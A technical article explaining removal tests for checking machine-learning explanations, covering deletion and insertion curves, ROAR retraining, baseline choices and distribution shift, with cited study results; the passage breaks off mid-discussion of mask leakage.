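# Removal tests of explanations: deleting features and deleting samples to check what a model relies on

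## Four ways to remove something, and what each one tests

A removal test checks an explanation that ranks items by their importance to a machine-learning model. The tester deletes the top-ranked items and measures how much the model's output or accuracy changes. If the ranking is right, the change should be large, and larger than the change from deleting the same number of items at random.

The items removed come from the data, which can be pictured as a table. Each row is a sample, such as a patient, a loan application or a photograph. Each column is a feature, such as age, income or the brightness of a single pixel, except for one column that holds the label, the answer the model should learn to predict. Training fits the model to these rows. A separate set of rows, the test set, is used to measure how often the model predicts the label correctly.

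An explanation can rank the columns or the rows of a dataset. Feature attribution scores each column for its part in a prediction. It works on a finished model and, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), does not change the model's parameters. Training data attribution scores each training row for its effect on the model's output, so it has to account for how the model was trained. Covert and Lee (2022), in the university lecture *Instance explanations*, say that holding out columns and holding out rows involve the same decisions about how to remove an item, which behaviour of the model to measure and how to turn the result into a score.

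### Why delete anything

Removal tests are meant to check faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness can matter legally. A US lender that rejects an applicant must give its principal reasons, and one US bank has proposed picking those reasons by their attribution scores. If the scores are unfaithful, the applicant gets the wrong reasons.

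Checking a prediction is simple because the table has a label column, but no column records what the model relied on. Real datasets rarely come with a ground truth for explanations, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, and researchers who want one usually have to build synthetic data. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

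When a heatmap over an image highlights something silly, either the explanation method is faulty or the method is fine and the model has learned something silly, and you can't tell which by looking. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable. Nauta and colleagues cite a demonstration that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Comparing methods doesn't solve the problem either, because two attribution methods can agree on a prediction and both be wrong about the model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes in passing.

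Deletion can show that an explanation is wrong. If the model relies on a column, removing it should change the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, which involves removing one event from a story and asking whether the ending changes.

They mainly study the explanation methods themselves. They show that 26 existing methods score a feature by simulating its removal, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures and how it summarizes the results. Occlusion, for example, sets one patch of an image at a time to zero and records the change in the prediction. SHAP averages the prediction over other values that the missing features could take. It summarizes the results with the Shapley value,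 a formula from game theory that averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added.

A removal test also needs a way to remove features, which creates a circularity because the test can favor explanations that remove them the same way. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 handwritten digits, deleted pixels from the top of each ranking and measured how much the classifier's loss (its error measure) grew, so that a higher score meant a better ranking. One ranking came from a method that blanks pixels with zeros. The other came from a method that handles missing pixels with a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the classifier when part of the image is absent. The zero-based ranking scored 10.3 against the other's 4.4 when the test also blanked pixels with zeros, but the same two rankings scored 0.5 and 3.2 when the test used the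 surrogate.

They also ran the test with a separate model, trained from the start on images with missing pixels. This setup didn't exactly match either method's procedure, and the surrogate-based ranking again did better, 3.7 to 0.7. They point out that a score from a different model measures how much information the pixels hold, not how faithful the ranking is to the original classifier. The same distinction applies to all the designs below.

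### Four designs

Most models cannot run with a column missing, so the cheapest test overwrites the column and leaves the model as it is. The tester puts in a baseline value, such as zero, the mean or a blurred patch, or shuffles the column among the rows. Only the input changes. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, give the shuffling version as

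$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $L$ the loss, $Y$ the label, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled column and $X_{-j}$ all the other columns. The result is evidence about whether this particular model uses column $j$. Within this design, testers can use different criteria. For comprehensiveness, they delete the features an explanation selects and look for a large drop in the prediction. For sufficiency, they keep only those features and look for a small drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

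A more expensive test deletes the column from the data altogether and trains a new model on what is left. For a single column this is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, applies the same idea to the top-ranked features of an attribution. The two formulas differ only in their first term, but the difference is large because $\hat f_{-j}$ is another model, trained without column $j$, that could learn to compensate using the other columns. The result is therefore evidence about the data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, prove that if both models are the best possible for their inputs, under squared-error or cross-entropy loss, a non-zero LOCO means that the column contains information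 about the label that all the other columns together do not.

The tester can also delete training samples, retrain, and check whether predictions on the untouched test set change. This is close to how attribution methods usually define a training sample's influence, which is the change in the model's predictions had the sample been absent (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). Retraining once per sample takes too much compute for a large model, so the methods estimate the change and the tester retrains for a few chosen deletions. In a typical test from *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the tester deletes the training images that a method ranks as most important for a test image and that share its label, retrains, and counts how many test images the model used to get right and now gets wrong. A high count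 supports the claim that training depended on the deleted images.

The remaining design deletes samples from the test set and scores the same model on the rest, without changing the model or its inputs. A well-known example comes from medical imaging, where most chest X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports far worse performance on the cases without drains, which are the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. For one such classifier, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on the subset with drains and 0.77 without. These numbers help test whether the overall score depends on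 one group of patients. They also make it plausible that the classifier relies on the tube, but they cannot establish it, since patients with drains may differ from the others in other ways visible on an X-ray.

### One small table

The designs can give very different results on a toy training table of 100 rows, 50 per class, whose two columns, a and b, both equal the label.

| Rows | a | b | Label |
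|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test set is a second table with the same make-up. The model reads only a and predicts its value, so its accuracy is 100%. A feature attribution correctly puts all the importance on a and none on b. The next table gives the accuracy after each kind of removal, first for a and then for b.

| Removal | What changes | Accuracy, using a | Accuracy, using b |
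|---|---|---|---|
| Set the column to 0 in the test rows | Input | 50% | 100% |
| Delete the column and retrain | Model | 100% | 100% |
| Delete training rows where the column is 1 and retrain | Model | 50% | 50% |
| Delete test rows where the column is 1 | Evaluation set | 100% | 100% |

Setting a to 0 makes the model predict 0 for every row, so it gets the 50 rows of class 1 wrong. Nothing else has changed, so the errors must come from the loss of a. Setting b to 0 instead adds no errors. The test therefore separates the correct explanation from the incorrect one, in which the model relies on b, and it does so through the mechanism the explanation describes.

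Retraining without a gives a new model that uses b and is 100% accurate. This accuracy shows that a holds no information that b lacks. Anyone who used it to judge the attribution would reject a correct explanation of the original model. Ewald and colleagues describe a slightly looser version, in which one feature is a noisy copy of another. The copy is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original feature is known.

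Deleting the training rows with a = 1 gives a misleading 50%, because the result is the same whichever column the model reads. Those rows are the whole of class 1, so a model trained on the rest has seen only the label 0 and will always predict it. Selecting the rows by b picks out the same 50 rows and gives the same drop, so the test would support the wrong explanation equally well. Deleting a single row changes nothing, since 49 identical ones remain. Covert and Lee list this as a drawback of leave-one-out scores, and it is one reason interactions between samples need separate treatment.

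Dropping the test rows with a = 1 leaves 50 rows of class 0, all of which the model already classified correctly. A model that ignored both columns and always predicted 0 would also score 100% on these rows.

Overwriting has its own weakness because it can create combinations of values that never occur in the data. Setting a to 0 produces rows with a = 0 and b = 1, which appear in neither table. This model is unaffected because it ignores b. A neural network that uses every feature might be affected, and part of its accuracy drop would then come from distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is tested on.

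### Three questions

The four designs test three things: what this model uses, what the data contain, and what training depended on. For the small table, the model uses column a, the data contain the same information twice, and training depended on the presence of both classes. All three answers are correct, but none can substitute for another.

A column can be informative without the model using it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which breaks the link between a removed column and the others, gave body mass index no credit. Another version, which fills in removed columns based on the known ones, did give it credit because it correlates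 with columns the model uses.

The reverse also happens. Ewald and colleagues simulated data in which two nearly identical features were unrelated to the target, but their fitted linear model still contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel on ordinary data. Shuffling x₁ alone stops them from cancelling, which raises the error and makes x₁ look important. This correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to learn about the data.

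The same split appears in real data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranks as important when the test shuffles its values without retraining the forest, but as quite unimportant when a new forest is trained on the shuffled data, presumably because other features carry much of the same information.

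Which ranking is better then depends on the use, and Chen and colleagues tested this in two settings. For a loan model, they set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the mean and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when features were ranked by the Shapley values that credit only columns the model uses. That ranking suits applicants because they have to deal with the bank's actual model. Chen and colleagues then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The Shapley values that spread credit over correlated columns recovered more of the true genes, which makes them more useful to a biologist, who no longer needs the model once the genes are found.

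The question about training is easy to confuse with the other two. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learner, meaning the training procedure and the models it tends to produce. They measure the latter by refitting many times. Their distinction concerns columns, but the small table shows why it also matters for rows. Nothing in its 100 rows favours a over b, so a second training run on the same data could produce a model that relies on b. The attribution that was correct for the first model would then be wrong for the second, even though both score 100%.

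## Deleting features from a model that is left unchanged

To check an attribution for one model, the tester overwrites features in the input and leaves the model unchanged. With an image classifier, the tester uses the attribution method to score every patch of a picture, then sorts the patches from highest to lowest. The tester replaces the top patch with a baseline value, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The tester repeats this for each patch down the list, keeping the earlier patches replaced. The deletion curve plots these probabilities against the share of the picture deleted. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, which leaves a small area under it. As a control, the tester repeats the procedure with the patches in random order, and then averages over many pictures.

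Some invented numbers for a picture of four patches:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, ranked order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The trapezoid rule gives areas of 0.30 and 0.55 under the two curves. Both curves start with the whole picture and end with a blank one, so the areas differ only because of the order of deletion.

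### Where the scores come from

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test that flipped single black-or-white pixels to colour photographs. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the predicted class, $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the total number of deletions, and the angle brackets denote an average over pictures. A larger value is better. In the table above, the value is 0.56 for the ranked order and 0.36 for the random order.

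Samek and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. They overwrote 9-by-9-pixel squares with random noise, starting with those each heatmap ranked highest, reasoning that a region is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, so the test covered only the top of each ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels, lowered the score most on all three datasets, as measured by the area over the score curve. Maps based on gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) did worse than random order on one dataset, SUN397. With the same classifier, they beat random order, at least at first, on pictures from the dataset used to train it. Samek and colleagues attribute the SUN397 result to pictures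 outside the range the classifier had learned to handle.

The margin over random order was also smaller for cluttered scenes, where evidence for the class is almost everywhere, so a random deletion is likely to remove some of it. An AOPC value therefore means little without the random-removal control for the same pictures.

The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. They wanted a replacement for the practice of comparing heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road loses marks under that practice. Their deletion score is the area under the curve described above, and their insertion score is the area under a second curve, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Both use the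 same sum:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

where $h_i$ is the probability of the class after step $i$ of $n$. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their own attribution method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. The popular method LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.122 and 0.694. But RISE computes its scores by dimming random parts of the picture to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero, so it may have had the advantage that Covert and colleagues found for methods that remove features the same way as the test.

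Inserting pixels from the top of the ranking produces the same images as deleting them from the bottom, in reverse order. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that the areas under the two curves are equivalent when the baseline value is the same. Insertion is in effect a check on the bottom of the ranking, since the model's prediction should change little while the supposedly unimportant pixels are deleted. A catalogue of such tests by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists dozens of papers, whose tests differ in deletion order, number of features deleted, output measured and way of summarizing the curve.

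Deletion and insertion favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real picture and stays near it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. A spread-out map does better on insertion because it restores more secondary evidence early, while a sharp map does better on deletion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE leads on insertion and its own method leads on deletion.

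For text, the corresponding scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. If $e$ is the set of words an explanation selects and $\hat y$ the class the model predicts for the full text $x$, then

$$\mathrm{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus e)_{\hat y}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(e)_{\hat y}$$

A better explanation has a larger comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a smaller sufficiency. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over four selection sizes, keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words for sufficiency and deleting the same percentages for comprehensiveness.

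### A test with a random-removal control

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applies deletion and insertion tests outside vision. The model is a neural network that takes 90 days of sales and promotions for one product in one shop and predicts the next 16 days. Kechyn drew 30 series at random from 174,685, masked the input positions from most to least important according to the attribution method, and tracked how far the forecast moved. It moved faster than under random masking, with a mean gap between the two curves of 0.217 (p = 0.000029). In the insertion test, restoring positions in ranked order recovered the original forecast faster than restoring them in random order, with a gap of 0.271 (p = 0.0027). The attribution method uses a random sample of background data, so Kechyn repeated the experiment with five different samples, and both results held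 each time.

This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the model on average, but much weaker evidence about any single forecast. The standard deviation of the gap across series was 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, at least as large as the mean gap. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a random order would beat the attribution on about one series in five for deletion and one in four for insertion. Kechyn also says the test doesn't show that every series is explained equally well.

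The ranking that passed the test covers single input positions and appears to come from a SHAP estimator, so its success may not extend to Kechyn's main proposal. That proposal divides a forecast among a few groups, such as recent trend and promotions, by revealing them one after another. Kechyn notes that the credit each group gets also depends on the order of revealing and on the baseline value.

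### Half-deleted inputs are strange

Blanking out much of a photograph causes severe distribution shift. If the classifier's confidence then drops sharply, the deleted pixels may have contained the evidence it relied on, or the classifier may behave erratically on pictures full of black specks.

Hase and colleagues think this complaint is incomplete. They say that when a fixed model's output changes after a tester replaces some features, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been normal means asking about a different model, trained on different data. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data about which features count as evidence. On an input unlike any training example, the output depends heavily on the random initial weights and the designer's choice of settings,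 which nobody meant to measure.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To delete the word, the tester replaces it with a special mask token. Every deletion therefore produces the same input, the mask token alone, which never occurs in the training data. Each word's importance is its own score minus the model's output for this token, which the model had no data to learn. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from earlier work, because they convey a different kind of information than people expect. The deletion score has the same defect because it uses the same outputs.

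I would not conclude that the score is meaningless.

A deletion score still correctly describes how the model responds to blanked inputs, which is useful when such inputs occur in practice, such as when applicants leave form fields empty. The objection is to treating the score as a measure of the evidence lost when a feature is deleted.

Deleting features creates unusual inputs, and the method of deletion can measurably change a model's output. Hase and colleagues deleted the same randomly chosen words in five different ways from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of replacement. On a dataset of film-review sentences, setting a word's internal vector to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than inserting the mask token. Wang and Wang ran a similar check on pictures, blanking random patches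 of different sizes. For the same total area, small patches lowered the classifier's confidence faster than large ones.

### Choosing the baseline value

Every baseline value has a drawback. Setting a region to zero deletes it completely but creates hard edges and an unnatural picture. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. A blurred patch looks more natural, but a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the blur and the surroundings, so the feature isn't really gone. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore blur for insertion and use a constant value for deletion. Wang and Wang found that zeros and blurring give more similar results as the patches get larger, and they recommend deleting large patches instead of single pixels.

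Even then, the choice of baseline value can change how methods rank. Wang and Wang scored eight existing attribution methods on six image classifiers, using zeros, the mean and blurring as baseline values. On one classifier, AlexNet, information bottleneck attribution (which injects noise to find what a prediction can do without) came first and RISE fifth under one baseline value, but they swapped places under the other two. A developer's choice between these methods for AlexNet would therefore depend on a default setting. On each of the other five classifiers, the same method came first under all three values.

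### Optimizing the score directly

A ranking can also score well because it was found by searching for a good score. Hase and colleagues included a deliberately crude method in their comparison of text explanations. It draws random sets of words, computes the sufficiency of each and keeps the best. With the same computing budget as the other methods, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

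A deletion score depends only on the order in which features are deleted, so Wang and Wang searched over orders directly, with a method they call TRACE. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. TRACE starts from some order, repeatedly swaps two patches, and keeps the swaps that improve the score, along with a few that don't, to avoid getting stuck. On pictures cut into 16 patches, it came very close to a bound that no order can beat. Wang and Wang compared methods by the area under the curve when the least important patches are deleted first, minus the area when the most important are deleted first. On a ResNet-18, TRACE scored 31.69, and the best of the eight existing methods scored 16.24.

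Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimize the areas under the curves by training instead of searching. They add a small network, Ra-NEM, that reads the classifier's internal representations and ranks the pixels. During training, they pick a random number $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels, replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjust Ra-NEM, but not the classifier, to keep the predicted class probable. Once trained, Ra-NEM ranks the pixels of a new picture about 3,000 times as fast as RISE. They say that optimizing these curves directly is new, as far as they know, but TRACE had done it two years earlier.

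Across four classifiers and 1,000 pictures, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it trailed RISE by 0.139. The size of its lead also depended on the baseline value. On the ConvNeXt classifier, it led RISE by 0.199 with zeros but by only 0.063 with blurring.

A model can also be trained so that its explanations score better. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) does this by adding the insertion and deletion scores to the predictor's training objective.

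A top score guarantees that deleting features in this order, with this baseline value, changes this model's output quickly, but it may not indicate a good explanation. Wang and Wang see value in the guarantee because if TRACE highlights part of a medical scan, a doctor knows that masking this part would change the prediction. But in their example, a photograph of a crane, TRACE's map becomes noisier as the patches get smaller, which they attribute to distribution shift. Deleting the most important features first rewards any deletion that lowers confidence, including one that merely confuses the classifier, and a thorough search will find such deletions. They prefer to delete the least important features first because confusing the classifier then lowers the ranking's score. They end by asking, without answering, whether the best-scoring ranking is "the desired explanation".

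A method optimized for these areas needs support from tests it wasn't optimized for. Ra-NEM's maps changed least when Møller and colleagues added slight noise to the input. The maps changed almost completely, as they should, when the classifier's weights were randomized. These results rule out maps that are unstable or don't depend on the model, but they don't show that the highlighted pixels are the ones the model relies on.

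### Training on deleted inputs

The most direct repair is to train the model on inputs with deleted features. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with most of its words deleted at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with deleted words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of replacing words.

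The explanation scores changed a great deal after the repair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness for the crude random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to reach on strange inputs because the model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the ranking of methods also changed. Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency before the repair, 11.93 to 20.00 (lower is better), but LIME was ahead afterwards, 27.08 to 30.96.

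Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, do the same for pictures. They set random pixels and small squares to zero in some of the training batches. Accuracy fell from 83.5 to 81.5% on Food101, a dataset of food photographs, and from 76.2 to 74.7% on the general image dataset ImageNet. Their measure, like Wang and Wang's, is the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves. These are the results for Food101:

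| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Under ordinary training, the signed version of integrated gradients looks like one of the worst methods, and keeping only the size of each score looks like an improvement. After the repair, the signed version is far ahead. Brocki and Chung's explanation is that pixels with negative scores are evidence against the predicted class, so deleting them should make the classifier more confident. Confidence did rise at first in the repaired model, but it fell immediately in the ordinary one, presumably because the disturbance from the black pixels outweighed the benefit of removing contrary evidence. A standard form of training that blanks out one rectangle per picture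 didn't produce the early rise, which suggests that the training deletions have to resemble those in the test.

Both repairs produce a new model. If that model goes into use, the test and the explanation apply to the same model, with a loss of a point or two of accuracy. If the original model is already in use, the result describes only a similar model. This limitation is greater for ROAR, which retrains after each round of deletion.

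### Replacing features with plausible ones

Another fix leaves the model unchanged and fills the gap with something realistic, but this is hard to do well. One of the five replacements that Hase and colleagues tried used a language model to propose likely words for the gaps and averaged the predictions over them. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement, perhaps because a plausible word adds evidence of its own.

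D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, report a more successful case, for systems that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They summarize each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, delete part of the graph, and use a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) to rebuild the detector's input features from what remains. Rebuilding the features from the full graph changed the accuracy of six detectors by between −0.10 and 0.30 AUC points, so the rebuilding itself had little effect. Deleting the chains of events that lead to an outcome lowered accuracy by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Deleting the same number of random nodes had effects ranging from a drop of 1.13 points to a gain of 1.45.

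They also checked whether the random deletion disturbed the input as much as the targeted one, which is normally just assumed in a random-removal control. If it doesn't, the control fails to cancel out the effect of giving the model an unusual input. Here, the random deletion moved the features about as far as the targeted one, so the difference in accuracy is hard to attribute to the size of the change.

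The result depends on how they trained the system. The network that encodes the graph was trained to separate graphs with and without the outcome chains, and without that objective neither deletion had much effect. When they trained the generator to separate them too, the control failed, because the targeted deletion clearly did more damage than the random one for only one of the six detectors. A generator trained to produce a contrast can produce it whether or not the detector relies on the deleted content.

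### Controlling how much is kept

Tests for language models have a further problem, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found in a recent method meant to soften deletion. Decoder-only models, such as Llama, write text one token at a time, each predicted from the text before it. The softened test keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the others to zero. Its version of sufficiency is

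$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta')}{\Delta_0}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when the whole input is zeroed, and $\Delta'$ the change after the partial deletion. Higher is better. The flaw is that a method with high scores across the board keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and earned 0.132. DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, kept 20 and earned 0.087. Random numbers won because they deleted less.

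Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, but they still beat several established methods on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it scored 0.520, only slightly above the 0.499 for random scores.

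In the curves, most attribution methods beat random scores only when the test keeps more than half of the words, although a good ranking should be most useful when few words remain. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need the surrounding context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their test still sets word vectors to zero, so the inputs remain unlike natural text.

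## Deleting features and training the model again

ROAR deals with distribution shift by training a new model on data with the same kind of gaps as the test data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original pictures.
2. Score every pixel of every training and test picture with an attribution method, and rank the pixels within each picture.
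3. Overwrite the top-ranked share of each picture with the mean colour.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design, from random initial weights, on the altered training pictures.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

A better ranking leads to lower accuracy after retraining. Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of pixels in images from ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 classifiers for every combination of dataset, ranking and deletion level to average out training noise. For comparison, they included two rankings that don't depend on the model: a random order and the output of a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

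### Most of the pixels can go

An ImageNet classifier that was 76.68% accurate on intact pictures was 0.5% accurate when a random 90% of the pixels were missing. A classifier trained on pictures with that many pixels missing was 63.53% accurate on them. So a random tenth of the pixels still holds most of the information about the class, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

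Hooker and colleagues then tested three popular attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture, here a black one, to the real picture, and multiply the sum by the difference between the two. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent, with 90% of the pixels deleted:

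| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

At this level, all three popular methods did worse than both random order and the edge filter. At the lower levels they also did worse than random order, except that guided backpropagation beat it by 0.4 to 1.6 points with 10% deleted. Guided backpropagation also did slightly better than the edge filter on all three datasets with 10% deleted, and again with 50%.

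SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of a picture, made gradients and integrated gradients worse. But squaring each map before averaging, or taking the variance across the copies (VarGrad), scored best by far. Squaring without averaging made the three basic methods only slightly better than random order. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for the size of the gap, but they noticed that the two best methods tend to delete whole objects, while the others delete scattered pixels.

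### When accuracy does not fall

If deleting the top-ranked features and retraining doesn't lower the accuracy, the features may be uninformative and the ranking bad. But the ranking may still be good if other features carry the same information. In the small table of the first section, deleting column a and retraining left the accuracy at 100%, although the original model relied only on that column. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also carry nearly the same information.

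Hooker and colleagues address this by deleting features at several levels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which should come when the last copy of the information is deleted. They saw such a fall on artificial data. It shows that copies existed, but reveals little about the order in which a ranking listed them. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, where two pictures from different classes differ clearly in two pixels, and either pixel is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only after both are deleted, so a ranking that puts the more distinctive pixel first scores the same as one that puts it second. The result also depends on how the data are expressed. If the axes are rotated until the whole difference lies along one coordinate, deleting that coordinate is enough to lower accuracy.

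### The retrained model is a different model

An attribution explains the original classifier, whereas ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy drops more than it does under random deletion, the deleted pixels must have been informative, and the original model "very likely" used them too.

That is a reasonable defence of positive results for a network that uses most of the information available to it, but it doesn't cover rankings that fail the test. As Hooker and colleagues point out, it also doesn't hold for models that ignore some of their inputs. A decision stump, a tree with a single split, uses only one column, even if another column duplicates it. When that column is deleted, the retrained stump uses the duplicate instead, so a random ranking that happens to delete both columns early can beat the correct one. For such models,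 they advise recomputing the attribution after every round of retraining. They consider deep networks exempt because every feature can contribute to the prediction, but that doesn't mean every informative feature does.

### The hole gives the class away

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A correct attribution highlights the object, and ROAR covers the whole object with a grey patch, but the patch still shows where the object was. The retrained classifier learns to locate the patch and reaches 100% accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attribution the worst possible score.

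This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who identified mask leakage as a general problem for ROAR. They separate the information in the pixels from the information in the mask, the pattern of deleted positions:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

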